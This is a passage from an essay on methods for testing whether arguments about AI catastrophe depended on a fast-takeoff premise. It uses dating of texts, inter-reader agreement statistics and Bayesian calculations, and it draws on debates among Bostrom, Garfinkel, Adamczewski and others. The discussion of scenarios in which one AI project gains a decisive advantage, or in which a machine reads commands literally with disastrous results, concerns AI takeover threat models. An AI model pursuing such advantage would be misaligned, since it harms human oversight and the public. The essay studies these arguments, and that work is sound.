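They also need to separate what an author believed from what the author merely supposed. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, complains that philosophers of science keep confusing the two. An engineer who designs a bridge for a once-in-a-century flood does not believe the flood is coming this year. Similarly, a researcher might study fast takeoff because it is the hardest case to survive, and could later call it unlikely without contradiction. The supposition may be enough to support a conclusion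 that safety work is worth doing, but it is not enough to support a conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

Bamford's main example helps with step 3. In the early nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where they had said. Popper held that the deviation had provisionally refuted Newton's law. Bamford replies that it would have refuted the law only if astronomers had good reason to think there was no such planet, but they knew very little about that part of the sky. They had assumed for convenience that the known bodies were the only influences.

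An awkward observation does not always count as evidence against a claim from the date it was made. Smooth progress in AI counts against fast takeoff only from the date by which people had good reason to expect a jump to have appeared in the record. A critic and a defender may choose different dates in good faith. The investigator should then run the comparison with both and report whether the result changes.

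When an argument rather than new evidence changes someone's mind, the relevant date is when that person could first have read the argument. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 Q&A thread, Garfinkel said that Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds seemed to have shifted opinion among people worried about AI. He saw no clear reason why the essay couldn't have been written in the mid-2000s. He also noted that machine learning had largely overtaken older approaches to AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out. He therefore doubted that people had simply responded to new evidence, and thought there must have been a mistake in either the earlier confidence or the later doubt.

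Step 4 is harder than it sounds because searching an author's writings for "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" will miss every text that uses neither term. The collection has to include every general summary of the risk argument, whatever words it contains.

### How well the readers agree

Suppose two readers code 50 texts and give the same code to 40 of them. That is 80% agreement, but some of it would happen by luck. If each reader codes 30 texts as silent, 10 as using the claim, 5 as listing it and 5 as calling it dispensable, two readers who assigned these codes at random would agree on

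$$0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42$$

of the texts. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the actual agreement with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.66$$

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Researchers usually regard 0.66 as decent.

High overall agreement between two readers can still hide disagreement about which texts to code as "dispensable." If each reader gives that code to 5 texts, they may have only 2 of those texts in common. In that case, 8 texts get the code from at least one reader, but only 2 get it from both. The dispute is about those few texts, so the readers should publish their agreement on each code, along with the passages they disagreed about.

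People who know this literature well have usually taken a side, partly because those who found the arguments unconvincing tended to stop reading, so pairing a critic with a defender is probably better than looking for two neutral experts. An assistant could remove names and dates from the texts before the pair reads them, though a mention of ChatGPT would still reveal the period.

### Copies, edits and recording dates

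The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. A copy from 2013 proves that the wording existed by then, but not that it was new, and a missing copy proves nothing. Some forums also store every revision of a post, which would show, for instance, exactly when Yudkowsky added his 2024 note to the top of his 2007 essay.

Publication dates can mislead even when a text has not been edited. Adamczewski completed *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) in February 2019, but it did not appear on his blog until 25 May. Garfinkel's interview with Lempel and colleagues appeared in July 2020, but Garfinkel says he recorded it about a year earlier. A reader who sees "2020" might think he had GPT-3 in mind, but he was speaking before it existed.

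Someone who edits a claim honestly leaves the old words visible. In the thread with Garfinkel, one commenter suggested that views on AI risk had changed because people trained in machine learning had joined the field. Rohin Shah answered that he, Christiano and Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, had all come from other areas. The commenter kept the original paragraph and added a marked note saying that the explanation failed in at least those cases, so anyone can now code both the claim and its partial withdrawal.

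*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 11 September 2019) offered a replacement for the premise about speed more than three years before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo reports hearing people dismiss the older picture of one project pulling far ahead, and he argues from historical cases that a gradual takeoff might still let one project win. In an edit at the top, he promises a much improved version within two weeks, so an investigator should code the two versions separately.

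Old surveys can show what a whole group expected. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI specialists how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years of human-level AI. The median answers were 10% and 75%. So most of the experts Bostrom consulted did not expect the jump that his book later analysed. But surveys like this rarely measure whether people would still worry if they didn't expect such a jump, which is what the accusation is about.

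### What the record leaves out

An author may leave a claim out because the argument doesn't need it, because every reader at the time took it for granted, or because of a word limit. An omission is evidence that the claim was inessential mainly in texts that claim to set out the full argument, as Soares's 2015 list does. Even then, it helps to check the supporting paragraphs for the missing claim. Soares's mention a machine that could "quickly gain" an advantage.

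A dated email or set of notes can count as evidence of a private view, but a recollection should not count for either side until somebody produces such a document. The commenter who answered Garfinkel remembered people at key organisations saying in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture of AI risk. Christiano's public essay on takeoff speeds came out in February 2018, so if the memory is right, the published record lagged behind private opinion by at least half a year. The commenter thought the real change was older still, but also described how unreliable such talk could be. For a time people were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though nobody was clear which people or how short the timelines were.

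**Selective quotation.** Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he put the chance of a really large jump, of the kind the classic arguments imagine, below 10%. He gave at least a one in three chance that the world will eventually change radically faster than it does now and, if it does, less than a 5% chance that the transition would take two years or less. A critic could accurately quote only the first figure, and a defender only the second. Garfinkel also warned that he didn't really know where the numbers came from.

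A group's majority view can change when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 8 of 10 early researchers treat fast takeoff as a premise, and 30 people then join, of whom 6 also treat it as one. The share falls from 80% to 35% (14 of 40).

This is close to what Garfinkel and the commenter disagreed about. As Garfinkel remembered it, the community a few years earlier had thought the risk very high and expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and he was fairly confident that average views had shifted. The commenter thought that most people still held roughly their 2017 views, and that newcomers with different views had become prominent. Shah said his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. All three had been around at the time. Garfinkel admitted that he was hazy about his own past views, and said a study of how the community's views evolved would be valuable.

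### If the old arguments were sound, why change them?

In the 2020 forum discussion that touched on utility functions, one participant challenged the case for AI risk by asking why researchers needed new arguments if the old ones were sound. The participant thought sound arguments should get refined, and that many of the newer arguments did not look like refinements.

One participant suggested that different people were now writing. The sceptic answered that this still counted against the old arguments, since newcomers who found them convincing would have repeated them. A third participant objected that a researcher who writes about a problem Bostrom missed has not shown that Bostrom was wrong.

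Participants also gave other explanations. One said that researchers had moved towards problems they could make progress on, because funded organisations need results. Another thought that people may have had to work with utility functions for a while before they could see what was wrong with them.

The sceptic is right that a change of argument is evidence against the old one, but the evidence is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers would change their arguments 90% of the time if the old ones were unsound, and 60% of the time if they were sound, because new people join the field and researchers don't build careers by repeating old work. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the old arguments were unsound should then raise that to 60% after seeing the change. A researcher who says "I used to find this convincing and no longer do, for these reasons" provides much better evidence,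 and anyone can check the reasons.

The participants could have checked *Superintelligence* to settle one part of the dispute, which was whether the book relies on a sudden jump. The third participant did not recall that it did, but had listened to the audiobook some time before and later edited the comment to sound less sure. The sceptic remembered most of the book as being about a single winning project, but hadn't read it in a while either. Adamczewski had published his analysis of that question the year before.

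*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* takes the middle position that people kept their basic assumptions and only became less confident that takeoff would be discontinuous. That may well be true, but losing confidence in a premise should have consequences, and they can be worked out.

### How much should the estimate fall?

The defender whose estimate fell from 42% to 18% in the earlier illustration was using a general formula. With F for a fast takeoff and D for a catastrophe, it is

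$$P(D) = P(D \mid F)\,P(F) + P(D \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)$$

Take someone who thinks catastrophe 80% likely if takeoff is fast and 20% likely if it is not. If evidence lowers her probability of a fast takeoff from 0.7 to 0.2, and changes nothing else, her estimate falls from 0.62 to 0.32. The fall equals the gap between the two conditional probabilities times the change in P(F), or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If she says that her estimate has hardly moved, there are two ways to make sense of it. One is that the gap was always small. For the estimate to fall by no more than 0.05, the gap can be at most 0.1, so she must have thought a slow takeoff nearly as dangerous as a fast one. The other is that something else has made her more worried about slow takeoff. To stay at 0.62 with the 0.8 unchanged, she would have to raise her probability of catastrophe in a slow takeoff from 0.2 to

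$$\frac{0.62 - 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8} = 0.575$$

That is nearly three times the old figure, and she should be able to say what persuaded her.

People rarely publish conditional probabilities, but we can sometimes calculate a minimum for them from the numbers they do publish. Suppose that someone in 2015 put catastrophe at 95% and fast takeoff at 70%. Even if a fast takeoff were certain to cause catastrophe, it would contribute only 0.70 of the 0.95. The other 0.25 has to come from the 30% of cases without one, so this person already thought catastrophe was at least 83% likely in those cases (0.25 divided by 0.3). He can truthfully say that fast takeoff was never essential to his conclusion. If he had put fast takeoff at 95% as well, the minimum would be zero, and his old numbers would not support that claim.

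A statement in words can serve the same purpose, though less exactly. One reader of Adamczewski's essay agreed that a slower takeoff makes the problem easier, but was highly confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough. They imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research and others speed it up, hoping that smarter systems will help with alignment. Someone who wrote that before the evidence came in can lower P(F) a good deal and stay worried without being inconsistent.

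Another reader pointed out that many people motivated by fast takeoff thought it less than 50% likely, and some thought it very unlikely. Suppose such a person gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if it happens and 2% otherwise. Her total risk of catastrophe is 0.08 + 0.018, or about 10%, and fast takeoff accounts for about four fifths of it. So a defender can't show that a premise was inessential by showing that she always doubted it. If the probability of fast takeoff falls to 2%, her total drops to under 4%, and she might reasonably decide to work on something else.

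The test assumes that F means the same thing throughout, but some people have changed its definition from "weeks" to "under ten years", which would raise P(F) without any new evidence. It also assumes that the evidence affects the estimate only through takeoff speed. If AI systems improve smoothly and also turn out to be easy to correct, the conditional probabilities should fall too, and 0.32 is too high.

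Checking whether people who doubt fast takeoff also worry less could test the formula, but only if those people weren't chosen for their optimism. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises conversations that AI Impacts held with four researchers, all of whom thought discontinuities relatively unlikely and were optimistic about safety. AI Impacts spoke to them because they were optimistic, so the conversations can't show how often the two opinions go together.

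### Hypotheses that arrive after the results

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr described a habit in his own field that he called HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". A researcher looks at the data, finds a pattern, and writes the paper as if she had predicted it. If she makes 20 independent comparisons in which there is no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the "predicted" result can't tell that she made 19 other comparisons.

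Kerr also discussed researchers who had hypotheses beforehand and left out the ones that failed. This is closer to what critics accuse defenders of AI risk of doing. An author who once relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and now presents the argument as if it never had one, has also left out a failed hypothesis. The new argument may be good, but readers will overrate the author's forecasting record and give the next forecast too much weight.

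Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, by calling a premise essential only after it has failed. Suppose a long book on AI makes 12 claims that a critic could plausibly call essential, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing within a decade. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, so a critic who waits for a failure could claim to have refuted most such books.

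On fast takeoff, critics can cite texts written before the dispute over the evidence, and before most of the evidence they now cite. Adamczewski argued in 2019 that three steps of Bostrom's case depended on a jump, and Garfinkel said something similar in his interview. Both were criticising the argument on its merits.

There is less early material from the critics on human values, but there is at least one example. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel discussed Bostrom's examples of machines that take an English command literally and cause a disaster. He had trouble seeing how developers would end up with such a machine. If they trained a system on examples of people responding to requests, or on human ratings of its behaviour, he expected it to learn the common-sense reading. He said this well before GPT-4, and it describes language models rather well. It does not show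 that Bostrom's conclusion depended on machines taking commands literally, which would need a separate check.

A defence with suspicious timing also needs to be examined on its merits. Bamford argues that Popper's label "ad hoc" explains little about why scientists reject a hypothesis, because bad ad hoc hypotheses usually have some other fault, such as assuming what they are meant to explain. Le Verrier and Adams proposed Neptune purely to explain an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers then found the planet.

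### Writing it down now

Anyone who makes or attacks the argument today can spare others most of this work. Adamczewski asked people who work on AI risk to say which argument motivates them. One reader answered in a review that he was moved most by the idea that AI will have a large impact and that it is worth trying to make that impact good. He expected people to handle misalignment if takeoff is gradual, but called this a general faith in humanity and said that nobody had a good concrete account of how they would do it. Because he put on record that he wasn't relying on fast takeoff, he can drop it later without embarrassment.

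A more useful declaration would include numbers, such as "Fast takeoff, meaning under a year from human-level AI to far beyond it, 70%; catastrophe 80% if so and 20% if not." From that one line, readers can work out that about nine tenths of the author's estimated risk comes from fast takeoff (0.56 of 0.62), and how far the total should move if she later changes her probability of fast takeoff. The author would also say what would make her give up the claim, and publish the text somewhere that keeps old versions, so that readers can still find the original if she revises it.

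Real examples are uncommon, and most are incomplete. The best is Christiano's advance statement about his bet with Yudkowsky, because it gave a number before the result. In 2026 an independent researcher who used Lakatos to criticise the debate about AGI listed three possible findings that would count against his own theory, which holds that current designs can't produce general intelligence at any scale. He gave them probabilities of about 10%, 5% and 15%. That is more than most critics offer. But one of the findings is that business AI projects fail less often because models get bigger, with no change in how firms use them. This would be hard to establish, because firms are always changing how they use AI. He says he would "update heavily" if all three findings came in, which may not mean giving up the theory.

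Forecasters who publish exact conditions can be shown to be wrong, which puts them at a disadvantage to those who write only that AI is "potentially very dangerous" or "mostly hype". Readers could correct for this by giving vague forecasters no credit when events go their way.

Garfinkel, who was sceptical of jumps, told Lempel and colleagues that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened. This gives a condition under which gradualists would be wrong. He recorded the interview about a year before it appeared, so the ten-year period ends around 2029.
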